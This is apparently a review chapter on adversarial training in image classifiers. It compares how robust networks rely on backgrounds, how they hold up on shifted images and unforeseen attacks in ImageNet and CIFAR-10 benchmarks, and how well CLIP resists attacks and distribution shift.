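In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to test how much networks rely on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and made several altered test sets. In Mixed-Same, a dog is cut out and pasted onto the background of another dog photograph, while in Mixed-Rand the background comes from a photograph of a random class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on having the right background.

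Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger background gap than the standard networks, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Moayeri and colleagues also express the gap as a percentage of accuracy on Mixed-Same. By that measure, the gap was 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5. A network that scored 80% with matching backgrounds would fall to about 72% with the first gap and 65% with the second.

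Here too, low accuracy could account for part of the difference. Among the standard networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, weaker ones depended more on backgrounds. One scored 69.7% on Mixed-Same and 56.1% on Mixed-Rand, a relative loss of 19.5%, slightly more than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost. Networks with the same kind of training that scored above 81% on Mixed-Same lost roughly 7 to 11%. Adversarial training at a radius of 5 removes nearly 20 points of standard accuracy, which alone should produce a larger gap.

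The difference between the norms is better evidence. At each of the five steps in radius, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of ResNet-50 have similar standard accuracy, with 74.1% and 73.7% at the smallest radii and 56.1% and 54.5% at the largest. If low accuracy were the whole explanation, the ℓ∞ networks should have background gaps at least as large as the ℓ2 networks', but their gaps were larger than the standard networks' only half the time. ℓ2 training in particular seems to increase dependence on backgrounds, as the dual-norm argument predicts.

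Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. They kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on this dataset, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds, using a test set split evenly between the two.

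| Test | Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks | Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, larger background gap than standard | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, larger gap than standard | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10, sensitivity to the object | Falls as the radius grows | Falls as the radius grows |
| Salient ImageNet-1M, sensitivity to core regions | Falls as the radius grows | No consistent fall |

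The new final layer was trained on Waterbirds without attacks, so its reliance on backgrounds must come from the fixed features. Adversarial training might strengthen background features, as Moayeri and colleagues argue, or it might weaken the features that distinguish one bird from another. The shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing takes up few pixels, and an attacker may be able to alter it within the norm ball. If adversarial training discards such details for that reason, the final layer has little left to use except the background. Both explanations predict the larger gap, so the Waterbirds test can't distinguish between them.

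The results extend to other architectures, with some exceptions. Moayeri and colleagues also tested ten adversarially trained Wide ResNets and one ℓ2-trained version each of ShuffleNet, MobileNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNeXt. The ℓ2 pattern held. For the Wide ResNet trained at a radius of 5, the background gap on ImageNet-9 was 50% larger than for the standard version. But some of the ℓ∞ networks had smaller gaps than the standard one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that these gaps are smaller because less accurate networks have less accuracy to lose. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover a real reduction in reliance on spurious features, because in their linear model ordinary training already ignores those features completely.

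*Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes another weakness of ℓ∞ training, which Duan and colleagues had discovered. The trained networks rely on a small number of pixels, so covering those pixels or adding noise to them can do unusual harm. This is unsurprising given the dual-norm argument, because a penalty on the sum of absolute weights tends to concentrate weight on a few inputs, while an ℓ2 penalty spreads it out. The paper also reports a training method that reduces this concentration and makes networks more tolerant of noise and covered pixels while preserving their resistance to attacks.

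### Smaller objects and busier backgrounds

Pasted objects look artificial, which might confuse some networks more than others. *ImageNet-E* (2023) avoids this by editing photographs with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can blend an object into its surroundings. It applies 11 edits to each of 4,352 animal photographs. Some edits make the background more complicated, and others shrink, move or turn the animal.

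A standard ResNet-50 scored 92.7% on the original images. It lost 13 points when the background became more complicated and 21 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the picture. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost considerably more than standard ones from both edits, and their losses grew with the training radius. These results agree with those of Moayeri and colleagues, who used a different dataset and changed the background in a different way.

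Low accuracy complicates this test too, since more accurate standard networks generally lost less. Swin-S, a transformer that scored 96.2% on the original images, lost 10.2 points on average across the edits, compared with 15.7 for ResNet-50. The larger losses on shrunken animals also fit the idea that adversarial training weakens core features. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail will have trouble recognizing a shrunken animal, which is nearly all fine detail, even if the network does not rely on the background.

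Training for shape did not help with these edits. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was about as accurate as the standard version on the original images, but it lost 24 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the picture, 3 more than the standard version lost. So even if adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, they don't necessarily rely less on what surrounds the object.

### A spurious feature that blocks attacks

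If spurious features help a network withstand attacks, adding one to the data should raise robust accuracy even without adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They tinted most images in five of the classes red and most images in the other five green, raising every value in the relevant color channel by a quarter of its range. The remaining images got the opposite tint. They then trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way on versions of the dataset in which the ratio of matching to opposite tints ranged from 1:1, where the tint is useless for predicting the class, to 19:1.

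Accuracy on test images tinted in the same way rose with the reliability of the tint, since the tint narrows ten classes down to five. Accuracy under attack rose even more, and the gap between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large as on clean images. A quarter of the range is about 64 pixel levels, eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10. An attacker limited to that radius can make a red picture slightly less red but can't turn it green, so the network keeps at least the information about the class that the tint provides.

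Changing the brightness instead of the colour had a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues also continued training their networks on images with natural backgrounds, either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand, and attacked each network on test images of the same type. Accuracy was higher in every case with Mixed-Same, where the background matches the object's class, than with Mixed-Rand, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack than on clean images.

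These experiments show that spurious features don't always make networks easier to attack. But the test images have the same correlation as the training images, so the results don't show that a tint makes a network more robust in general. On a test set with the tints reversed, the network that relies on them most should do worst. High robust accuracy can therefore partly reflect reliance on a feature that would lower accuracy on data with a different correlation.

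Adversarial perturbations can also contain spurious features. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained networks on adversarially altered images with the wrong labels, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and found that the networks relied heavily on backgrounds. When the alterations instead made each picture plausibly resemble its new class, accuracy on the hardest group in Waterbirds was 12% higher than with ordinary training. This method differs from adversarial training, which keeps the correct labels, but the results suggest that some perturbations fool a standard network by imitating a background.

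### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, gave the first explanation of why ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some cases. They analysed a different linear model, in which the core feature is noisy, so even ordinary training puts some weight on the spurious feature. Adversarial training can then increase or decrease that weight.

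The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centred on yμ₁. The spurious feature is centred on yμ₂ with probability ζ and on −yμ₂ otherwise, so ζ = 0.5 means that it carries no information and ζ = 0.95 matches the training images in Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues describe how easy each feature is to use by its separability,

$$m = \mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$$

which is the squared distance of the centre from zero, measured in standard deviations. For a single input with a standard deviation of 1, a centre at 0.5 gives m = 0.25, and the sign of the feature then reveals the centre's side 69% of the time. A centre at 2 gives m = 4 and 98%.

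Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack and the weights keep changing in response to each other, so Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it once to attack the whole training set, and fit a second classifier to the attacked data. They compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time. If the second classifier is more accurate on this test data, the attack has reduced the harm from the spurious correlation.

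A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose both centres are at 1, ζ = 0.6, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.01 moves both features 0.01 towards the wrong label. The core feature's average, measured towards the correct label, falls from 1 to 0.99, a loss of 1%. The spurious feature matches the label only 60% of the time, so its average is only 0.2 and falls to 0.19, a loss of 5%. The same shift removes a larger share of the spurious feature's average, and the second classifier relies on that feature less.

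With ζ = 0.95, the spurious feature is almost as reliable as the core one, and the outcome depends on which feature's centre is farther out. If the core centre is at 2 and the spurious one at 1, the core feature loses 0.5% of its average and the spurious feature loses 1.1%, so the attack still helps. If the centres are swapped, the core feature loses 1% and the spurious feature about 0.6%, and the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

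Wang and colleagues' exact solution shows the same pattern. With a moderate correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data across a wide range of separabilities. With a strong correlation, they improved accuracy when the core feature was more separable than the spurious one and reduced it when the core feature was less separable. ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent gains. An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it barely changes a spurious feature to which the first classifier gives little weight.

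This could explain Moayeri and colleagues' mixed results with ℓ∞ training. Real backgrounds differ in how well they predict the label and how easy they are to recognise, so the training would do harm with some networks and datasets and help with others. In Waterbirds, the correlation is strong and water is probably easier to recognise than a species of bird, so Wang and colleagues' model predicts harm. However, only six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap there, and the model does not explain why the other four did not.

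Wang and colleagues checked the solution on artificial data with two inputs and a linear classifier. Both the two-stage method and adversarial training with a new attack at every step matched the theory, so the two-stage shortcut looks reasonable here. ℓ2 perturbations produced gains in a few settings but not in neighbouring ones, and the researchers attributed those gains to noise.

The effects in the model are also very small. In the example with both centres at 1 and ζ = 0.6, the attack lowers the second classifier's weight on the spurious feature, relative to the core one, from 0.102 to 0.098. Accuracy on the balanced data rises by about 0.02 percentage points. Small changes are expected because an ε of 0.01 is a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation, but they give little idea of what happens at the radii people use to defend image classifiers.

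Separability may also not be the property that matters. Multiplying a feature by three leaves its separability unchanged, because its centre and standard deviation grow together, but makes it three times harder for an ℓ∞ attacker to disturb. This is the effect of scale that Moayeri and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues fixed every standard deviation at 1 in their comparisons, so a more separable feature was always larger too. Researchers could easily vary scale and separability independently in artificial data, but this would be much harder with photographs, since Wang and colleagues know of no good way to measure the separability of a real background.

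## Running both tests on the same models, 2021 to 2026

From 2021 onwards, researchers tested large collections of adversarially trained networks both under attack and on shifted images, and their main conclusions seem to contradict each other. Croce and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robust accuracy were also more accurate on shifted images. Liu, Dong and colleagues reported a trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy on ImageNet in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023; journal version 2025).

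Both findings hold because Croce and colleagues mainly compared robust networks with one another, while Liu and colleagues compared robust networks with standard ones of the same architecture.

### Robust networks compared with one another

For the 2021 version of RobustBench, Croce and colleagues collected 39 CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 17 trained against ℓ2 attacks. They tested them on CIFAR-10-C and on two sets of new images, CIFAR-10.1 (about 2,000 photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10) and CINIC-10 (which includes shrunken ImageNet photographs). On all three test sets, networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher accuracy on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained networks, particularly the ℓ2 ones, tended to do considerably better than networks with standard training.

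Croce and colleagues mention that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher standard accuracy. This is expected on a leaderboard, because the best entries tend to be large networks trained on extra images, which improves accuracy with and without an attacker. Their best ℓ2 network had a standard accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 94.8% for the standard network in the collection. Such networks will do well on new photographs, whether or not their resistance to attack helps, if standard accuracy largely determines accuracy on those photographs, as Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet.

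To separate the two, one needs networks with similar standard accuracy but different robust accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, published scores for many CIFAR-10 networks, including these three pairs (the names are those of the training methods):

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORT | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
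| MART | 87.5% | 56.7% | 70.2% |
| DDPM | 88.7% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| RST | 89.6% | 59.8% | 71.5% |
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| DyART | 93.6% | 64.7% | 77.2% |

In each pair, the first network is about 6 points more robust but slightly less accurate on shifted images, in line with its slightly lower standard accuracy. Li and colleagues list 20 leading networks, with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%. All 20 are 16 to 19 points less accurate on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

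Li and colleagues found the same result in their full collection of 706 networks, most of which they trained themselves with varied architectures and settings. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the original test set showed no evident correlation with standard accuracy on shifted images, and on ImageNet the correlation was weak. But standard accuracy on the original test set predicted standard accuracy on shifted images very well for most shifts, with an R² above 0.9. They attribute the missing correlation to differences in how networks trade accuracy against robustness.

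The OODRobustBench researchers criticise the RobustBench analysis on their website for relying on only three shifts and 39 networks, all ResNets or Wide ResNets. They argue that a linear trend in such a narrow group is unsurprising and unreliable for prediction. The RobustBench correlation is therefore weak evidence that resistance to attack itself helps with new photographs.

### Each network compared with its standard version

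Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models, including standard and adversarially trained versions of several architectures. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for adversarial training. Each table cell gives the score with standard training, then with adversarial training. ImageNet-C scores are 100 minus the mean corruption error relative to AlexNet, so higher is better.

| Architecture | Standard accuracy | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C |
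|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 23.0 → 21.8 | 23.3 → 15.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 74.2 → 66.2 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 40.1 → 45.1 | 55.4 → 40.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 45.6 → 39.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 34.3 → 36.6 |

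The robust ConvNeXt-L is 13 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the robust ResNet-50, but 8 points less accurate than the standard ConvNeXt-L. Accuracy on new photographs therefore rises with robust accuracy among the robust networks, but falls with it between the two versions of ConvNeXt-L.

Liu and colleagues' results show both patterns. They trained 12 robust networks, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 34.1% to 62.3%. When the networks are sorted by AutoAttack accuracy, their average score over the study's ten test sets rises from 30.2 to 44.7, with only two small drops. Yet all except the ViTs score lower on average than their standard counterparts.

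Those averages overstate the effect of shifts somewhat, because three of the ten sets (the validation set, the same set with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2) contain ordinary ImageNet images or close equivalents. ResNet-50's average falls from 34.1 to 30.2, and these three sets account for three quarters of that fall. For ConvNeXt-L they account for about a quarter, and the largest single loss is on ImageNet-A, from 41.3% to 14.1%.

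The trade-off within an architecture could still come entirely from lower standard accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't adjust for this, but a rough check is possible from their scores. Their adversarially trained ResNet-152 has a standard accuracy of 72.4%, and VGG19, an older convolutional network with standard training, has 72.2%. The two also score nearly the same on ImageNetV2 (60.0% and 59.7%), ObjectNet (13.0% and 13.4%) and ImageNet-V, a set of objects seen from unusual viewpoints (9.4% and 9.6%). On renditions, however, the robust ResNet-152 scores 47.2% and VGG19 only 27.6%.

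This is only one pair, with different architectures, but it agrees with Taori and colleagues' results on a newer set of robust networks. It also gives no sign of an extra loss on ObjectNet, which one would expect if adversarial training had greatly increased reliance on backgrounds. (The robust networks here were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the clearest evidence of greater reliance on backgrounds concerns ℓ2 training.)

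Liu and colleagues attribute the gains on renditions and sketches to greater reliance on shape. To measure which frequencies each network relies on, they removed fine detail from images with a low-pass filter and recorded the lowest cutoff at which the network still classified each image correctly. The average cutoff was 32.1 for the standard ResNet-50 and 22.8 for the robust one, and it was also lower for the robust version of every other architecture they compared. These results agree with the earlier frequency studies. Liu and colleagues conclude that shape-based features don't carry over well to other real-world changes, such as a new viewpoint.

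The vision transformer is the one exception they report to the trade-off. Adversarial training raised ViT-B's average from 35.8 to 39.1. They suggest that a transformer has few built-in assumptions about images, so the attacked images help it as data augmentation would. The gain may also reflect a weak baseline. The standard ViT-B in the table reached only 75.8% on ordinary images, while the same architecture reached 83.6% after a first stage of training without labels. ViT-B's gains came from renditions, sketches, stylised images and corruptions. Like the other architectures, it became slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and unusual viewpoints.

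Combining the standard and robust versions of a network might recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. *Natural Jammers*, by Zhang and colleagues, compared a standard ResNet-50 with its robust 4/255 version image by image. A rule that always chose the correct answer when either network gave it would be about 80% accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 76% for the standard network alone.

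One CIFAR-10 entry in Li and colleagues' tests combines two networks, a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-152, using a method called adaptive smoothing. Its accuracy is 95.2% on standard images, 69.5% under attack and 79.0% on shifted images. Compared with the BDM network, the most robust in their list, its robust accuracy is about 1 point lower and its accuracy on shifted images is 3 points higher.

### Whether protection against attack survives a shift

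The shifted images discussed so far were not attacked, but a defender also needs to know whether a network that resists attacks on clean photographs still resists them in fog. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their shifted images and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on the shifted images. They describe the robustness as maintained under the shifts, but the correlation could be strong even if every network's robust accuracy fell sharply.

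Li and colleagues measured the drop on a much larger scale. Their 706 networks include 396 trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks, and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks. They attacked each network on the original test set and on 79 shifted ones. Of these, 75 are the usual 15 corruptions at five severities, and the other four contain new images. For CIFAR-10, the four are CIFAR-10.1, the similar CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, and shrunken renditions from ImageNet-R. For ImageNet, they are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. In the overall score, new images and corruptions each count for half.

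AutoAttack would have been too slow for 80 evaluations per network, so the researchers used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster. On the RobustBench networks, MM5's estimates of robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average. Ten further checks suggested that MM5 is about as accurate on shifted images.

On average, the shifts lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for the ImageNet networks. Some shifts lowered it much more. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 30 points in fog, 32 at low contrast and 38 on renditions.

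Part of the drop comes from ordinary mistakes, because an image that the network gets wrong before the attack also counts as a failure. The BDM network was right on 93.2% of ordinary images before the attack and 70.7% after it, so 76% of its correct answers survived. On shifted images it was right on 76.0% before and 44.4% after, so only 58% survived. If 76% had survived there too, robust accuracy on shifted images would have been about 58% instead of 44%. Roughly half of the 26-point drop therefore comes from ordinary mistakes and half from weaker protection against the attack. For the most robust ImageNet network, a Swin-L whose robust accuracy fell from 59.8% to 23.6%, ordinary mistakes account for about two thirds of the drop.

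Li and colleagues also conclude that progress brings diminishing returns, since the most robust networks lose the most percentage points. But the losses are nearly equal as a share of each network's initial robust accuracy. Averaged over shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, the BDM network lost about 31 points from 70.7%, or 43% of its robust accuracy, while the least robust of the 20 listed networks lost 18 points from 43.3%, or 42%.

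Robust accuracy on ordinary images predicted robust accuracy on most kinds of shifted image closely, again with an R² above 0.9. The prediction was less reliable for noise, fog, low contrast, renditions and ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues then extended each straight line to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images:

$$R_{\text{limit}} = 100 \times \text{slope} + \text{intercept}$$

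This puts the limit on shifted images at 66% for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, 71% for ℓ2 training and 43% for ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, the slope was about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on clean photographs brought about one more point in fog.

The slopes describe existing networks well, but the limits are much less certain. On ImageNet, the limits lie 40 points beyond the best network in the data. They also depend on the scale, because Li and colleagues fitted their lines to plain percentages. On the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used, there would be no such limit, because any rising line predicts a perfect score on shifted images for a network with a perfect score on ordinary ones.

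Methods designed for shifted images still leave networks vulnerable to attack. A network trained with Kireev and colleagues' perceptual method reached 80.3% accuracy on shifted images without an attack, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.1% even on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains on several kinds of attack and penalises differences in loss between them, to encourage features that generalise better. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of network.

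They also adapted the effective robustness measure to attacks, using it to measure how far a network's robust accuracy on shifted images exceeds the level that the linear trend predicts. For the alternative defences they compared, the excess ranged from −0.8 to 2.6 points. Extra training data helped, and vision transformers did best among the architectures. A few training methods did much better than the trend predicts, but only on unfamiliar attacks.

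### Attacks that training did not anticipate

Adversarial training prepares a network for one norm ball, and a real attacker need not stay inside it. Li and colleagues ran six unforeseen attacks on unshifted images. For the networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, they were:

1. An ℓ∞ attack with a larger radius, 12/255 instead of 8/255.
2. An ℓ2 attack with a radius of 0.5.
3. PPGD, which limits the change in LPIPS distance instead of pixel values.
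4. LPA, which does the same with a penalty in place of a strict limit.
5. ReColor, which changes the colours of the image.
6. StAdv, which distorts the image by shifting pixels around.

Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for this group compared with the attack used in training. It fell by 42 points for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks and by 22 for the ImageNet networks. (The norms and radii of the first two attacks differ between the groups, so the drops are not directly comparable.)

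Resistance to one norm-bounded attack predicted resistance to others well, with an R² above 0.7 across different radii and norms. It also predicted resistance to ReColor fairly well. But for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it had almost no relation to resistance to LPA or StAdv. A ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training averaged 45.5% accuracy under the two norm-bounded attacks but only 19.1% under the other four. A higher rank on a norm-based leaderboard therefore does not guarantee better protection against attacks that warp the image.

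Perceptual adversarial training, the LPIPS-based defence of Laidlaw and colleagues, had the opposite strengths. One version scored 48.4% under the four attacks without a norm limit and 28.6% under the usual ℓ∞ attack. Li and colleagues caution that such comparisons are not entirely fair, because some of the test attacks resemble those used to train that network. An attack is unforeseen only relative to a particular defence, so a benchmark with six fixed attacks will suit some defences better than others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) offers more attacks, but Li and colleagues left them out because of the computation they require.

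### Networks whose rank depends on the test

These CIFAR-10 scores from Li and colleagues show how much the choice of test can matter. The last column averages the six unforeseen attacks.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
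| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| MART | 87.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% | 35.5% | 32.6% |
| HE | 85.1% | 66.9% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |

CARD-Deck, which uses compressed networks, led RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions. It has the highest accuracy in the table when there is no attacker, but the lowest under attack. Its designers aimed for high average accuracy on corrupted images rather than resistance to attack. The three adversarially trained networks lose 8 to 11 points of standard accuracy, and more on shifted images, in exchange for resistance to attack.

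HAT's robust accuracy is 4 points higher than MART's on ordinary images but slightly lower on shifted ones, mainly because of noise. It dropped by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with 9, 12 and 8 for the average network. If HAT had lost only the average amount on these three corruptions, it would have scored about 3 points higher on shifted images and stayed ahead of MART. In the leaderboard of 396 networks, HAT ranks 22nd on ordinary images and 57th on the average of shifted images and unforeseen attacks. Li and colleagues observed similar but smaller drops in some networks trained with strong augmentation such as AutoAugment, but they do not establish the cause.

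HE moves the other way, from 70th place to 3rd. It combines adversarial training with hypersphere embedding, which fixes the length of the feature vector in the network's last layer. On shifted images it does about as well as its robust accuracy predicts, so its rise comes entirely from the unforeseen attacks, where it beats the linear trend by about 16 points. Stronger attacks would make that result more convincing, because some of HE's advantage could come from attacks that work poorly on its unusual last layer. Li and colleagues compared MM5 with AutoAttack, but they had no similarly strong reference for the four attacks without a norm limit.

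Even with a single kind of attack, models' ranking can depend on the perturbation radius. Liu and colleagues compared their own robust ResNet-152, trained at 4/255, with an earlier one trained at 16/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their version scored 46.7% and the earlier one 41.0%, but at 8/255 the earlier one did better. They therefore plot accuracy over a range of radii instead of reporting one number.

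## Large pretrained models, 2021 to 2026

Adversarially trained networks resist small worst-case perturbations but gain little accuracy on new photographs. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, does much better than standard networks on several natural shifts without any adversarial training, but small worst-case perturbations still fool it. Researchers have since tried to make CLIP resist these perturbations without losing its gains on shifted data.

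### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. The image encoder φ turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder ψ does the same for a sentence. Training pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture x, one writes a sentence t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the class whose embedding points in the most similar direction:

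$$\arg\max_{k} \; \cos\left(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\right)$$

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples from the dataset it classifies. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted photographs by up to 75%.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests CLIP and standard networks of the same architecture on natural shifts and adversarial attacks. The attacks in the table have an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and use 1,000 ImageNet images.

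| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| FGSM, one gradient step | 8.3% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 6.7% |
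| BIM, repeated gradient steps | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| NES, no access to gradients | 57.9% | 30.5% | 75.5% | 42.8% |

CLIP's ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but 25 points more accurate on renditions and 4 points more accurate on ObjectNet. It is also less accurate on ImageNetV2, although its accuracy drops only 7 points from ImageNet, compared with 13 for the standard network.

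BIM defeats both CLIP and the standard networks, so it reveals little difference between them. The difference is clearer with NES, which has to estimate the gradient from the network's outputs. Under NES, the standard ResNet-50 still gets about 76% of its originally correct answers right, compared with 51% for CLIP, so CLIP's lower starting accuracy explains only part of the gap in accuracy under attack. CLIP's ResNets do about as well as the standard ones against perturbations made for a substitute network, but its vision transformers do worse.

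CLIP also has a weakness that standard networks mostly lack, because it recognizes written words. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class at several places on each test image, an attack that requires no gradients or norm ball. CLIP's robustness was 34.7% lower on average than that of the standard networks.

CLIP's advantage is smaller on computer-generated corruptions than on natural shifts. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, recorded how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model keeps on shifted data. CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 71% on natural shifts and 40% on artificial ones. A ResNet-50 listed as "Adv-Smooth", which presumably combines adversarial training with smoothing, kept 39% on natural shifts and 65% on artificial ones. Its ImageNet accuracy is only 44.3%, however, so its accuracy on artificial shifts is about 29%. An ordinary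 ResNet-34 kept only 47% of its accuracy on artificial shifts but still scored higher, at about 35%.

### Why the gain fades with fine-tuning

Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that larger and more varied training sets help a little on natural shifts. CLIP differed from earlier models in its training data, training objective and use of ImageNet labels, so its larger gain could come from any of these.

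Radford and colleagues tested the effect of ImageNet labels by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Effective robustness was high when they used only a few examples per class and shrank as they added more. A classifier fitted to ImageNet can use patterns that hold only in ImageNet, which the zero-shot classifier could not learn because it was not fitted to that dataset.

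*Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* averages the weights of the zero-shot model with those of the fine-tuned one to keep more of the zero-shot model's robustness to distribution shift. Compared with standard fine-tuning, this greatly improved accuracy on shifted data and preserved high accuracy on the target data.

Captions may matter less than images for robustness to natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compares CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned ImageNet images. Both followed roughly the same trend on natural shifts, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) points to seemingly contrary evidence that models trained on large datasets with descriptive, consistent captions transferred better than models trained on images alone.

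Part of CLIP's advantage also depends on the choice of ImageNet as the starting point. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that researchers who measured effective robustness from YFCC-15M, a collection of web photographs, found no model, including CLIP, significantly more robust than the others. The reason may be that CLIP does well on sketches and paintings mainly because the web contains many of them. Radford and colleagues suspect something similar. They found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, and CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, less than a linear classifier on raw pixels.

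More worryingly, CLIP may have seen the test images during training. Wang and colleagues attribute at least part of its robustness to such overlap. In Radford and colleagues' own check, the median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, but they could not verify how many copies their detector missed. ObjectNet is the best check because its pictures are newer than CLIP's training set. CLIP's ResNet-50 beats the standard ResNet-50 there despite having much lower ImageNet accuracy, and copied test images can't explain that lead.

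Frequency also offers a partial explanation. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) gradually replaced the amplitudes of an image's frequency components with those from another image, but kept the phases, which carry most of the visible structure. The stability of a network's predictions under this change helped explain the effective robustness of CLIP models with averaged weights, better than standard accuracy did. But no measure they tried explained robustness consistently across shifts and methods.

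### Adversarial fine-tuning with text labels

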